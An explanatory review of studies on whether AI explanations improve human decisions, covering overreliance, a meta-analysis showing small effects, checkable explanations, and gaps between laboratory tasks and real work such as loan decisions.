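Explanations can change which cases people get right without changing their overall accuracy. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had online workers judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answer questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so there was room for each to correct the other's mistakes. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions.

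Every worker who received advice also saw how confident the AI was, and some saw an explanation too. For reviews, the explanation was usually a set of words that LIME highlighted, and for law questions it was a short argument. On the beer reviews, workers were right 82% of the time by themselves, 89% with the AI's advice and confidence, and 88% when they also saw LIME's explanation of the AI's answer. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any task.

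Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Suppose the AI is right about 84 of 100 reviews. If an explanation leads people to accept 2% more of the 84 right answers and 10% more of the 16 wrong ones, they gain about 1.7 correct decisions and lose 1.6. A study that reported only overall accuracy would find almost no effect, even though people had become worse at catching mistakes.

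At the time, no software could write good enough arguments for the law questions, so a team member wrote a persuasive argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. Language models can now write such arguments on demand. An exploratory analysis in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar pattern. People relied on the AI more when a language model explained its predictions, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and their accuracy did not change meaningfully.

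*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance, which means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, by 2.1 points for one form of advice and 3.8 for another. But the experiment found no evidence that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. When an AI is usually right, people can make better decisions on average just by accepting more of its advice, without getting better at spotting mistakes. If the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, people who become five percentage points more likely to accept any advice gain four correct decisions and lose one.

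### The average effect across studies

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study measured how often people made the right choice in a classification task. The effects are again in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Participants | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
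| AI with explanations against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Only the second comparison isolates the effect of explanations, and that effect is tiny. Workers' accuracy in the beer review task had a standard deviation of about five percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 standard deviations would be a gain of about half a point.

Even this may be too high. The average was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples from the data did not differ significantly.

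The first row helps show why explanations can look more useful than they are. When an experiment compares people who have an explained AI with people who have no AI, the benefit of the AI's accuracy is credited to the explanation. In a medical example listed by Bansal and colleagues, people predicting hypoxaemia, or low blood oxygen, had an accuracy score of 0.66 unaided and 0.78 with an explained model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model alone scored 0.81. The model evidently helped, but these figures don't show whether its explanations did.

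Haag also describes a study of medical images by Herm (2023). People performed better and reported less effort with explanations of why the model made its prediction than with kinds that gave more information. That is a reason to prefer simpler explanations for such a task. Neither experiment measured patient outcomes.

### When explanations help

An average near zero could hide some situations where explanations help a lot and others where they do harm. Haag argues that the effect depends on how well an explanation fits the task. The studies vary somewhat, but much of the variation comes from five results. The rest differ little more than one would expect by chance. If explanations help a lot in some situations, most of these studies did not test those situations.

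Explanations may reduce overreliance when they make the AI's answer easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023, cited in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026) tested this by asking participants to find the right exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to follow, people accepted fewer wrong answers than they did without an explanation. If the AI draws its path through the maze, checking whether the path crosses a wall takes much less effort than solving the maze.

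Highlighted words in a review don't offer this kind of check. If the AI highlights a cheerful opening sentence, the reader still has to read to the end to find out whether the reviewer changed their mind. Bansal and colleagues suspected that some workers stopped at the highlighted sentence. In a pilot study, highlighting the evidence for both answers reduced over-reliance, but it also helped less when the AI was right.

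By the same reasoning, scores of 2 for debt and 1 for missed payments would do little to help a loan officer judge whether an applicant will repay. A note that the model counted six missed payments would be more useful, because the officer could check that number against the applicant's records. This check would catch a mistake in the data, but not in how the model uses the data.

The difficulty of the cases matters too. In the book review task, the AI mostly made mistakes on reviews that people found easy. When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer improved accuracy by about 5% on the book reviews but reduced it on the beer reviews and law questions. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*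 (2026) also concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support.

To understand an explanation, people may need to know about the explanation method, the subject, or both. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the flawed model. The chatbot experiment suggests that teaching people about a method for a few minutes can prevent some misreadings.

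Knowledge of the subject should help people recognise a wrong answer, and *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites earlier research in which non-experts were more likely to over-rely on AI. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, professional analysts decided a typical case about 12% faster than other participants but were no more accurate. This is weak evidence against the value of expertise, because the study had only five professionals, who also reviewed cases outside their field.

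### Do people notice a bad explanation?

People sometimes notice that something is wrong without working out what it is. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, the rearranged charts made people doubt the model, although the researchers had altered only the explanations. Respondents rated those explanations about as reasonable as the real ones, and few said they suspected them.

People seem to react more to implausible explanations than to unfaithful ones. In the pilot study by Bansal and colleagues, workers were confused when the highlights did not seem to match the AI's behaviour. In one version of the main experiment, a researcher chose the highlighted phrases by hand, so they did not show how the AI had reached its answer. On the beer reviews, 70% of workers with these highlights found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. Workers with these highlights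 were not significantly more accurate than those with LIME's highlights.

*Imperfections of XAI*, a study of 136 people, found that incorrect explanations affected how much people relied on an AI and how well they performed with it, though they may have been influenced by the errors without noticing them. Research cited in *AI Knows Best?* suggests that people are more likely to question an AI when its visual and written explanations conflict, but that two wrong explanations together can mislead them further.

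People can notice that an explanation method is unstable only if they have at least two explanations to compare. None of the experiments by Kaur, Xuan, Kaufman, Bansal and their colleagues tested whether people notice when a second run of the same method gives a different explanation. Most of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed had seen methods disagree, but they routinely used more than one. A refused applicant usually gets a single letter, which would not show that another run might have produced different reasons.

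### How laboratory tasks differ from real work

Most people in these experiments had little at stake. The workers who judged reviews earned $3.35 on average for about 13 minutes, including a bonus for accuracy. Someone who approves loans for a living has more reason to check the AI's advice, but also has many cases to get through and may stop checking after months of mostly correct advice. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* acknowledges that its controlled setting can't capture such long-term effects.

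The review workers also learned after each answer whether they had been right, which gave them a chance to adjust how much they relied on the AI. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Bansal and colleagues left out ambiguous reviews because they needed a clear right answer to measure accuracy, but in real work people are often there to decide the ambiguous cases.

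Kaur and colleagues watched data scientists who had an unfamiliar dataset and a model they had not built. The data scientists might have noticed more in their own data, but they might also have been more inclined to explain away a strange result in a model they had spent months building.

The decision experiments also cover only some of the reasons for giving explanations. Haag's analysis counts correct classifications, so it leaves out whether an explanation saves time, teaches people something or helps them justify a decision to a customer. In the credit and loan studies by Xuan and colleagues and by Kaufman and colleagues, participants judged other people's applications. Neither team followed applicants who had been refused to see whether an explanation helped them correct an error or get a loan later.
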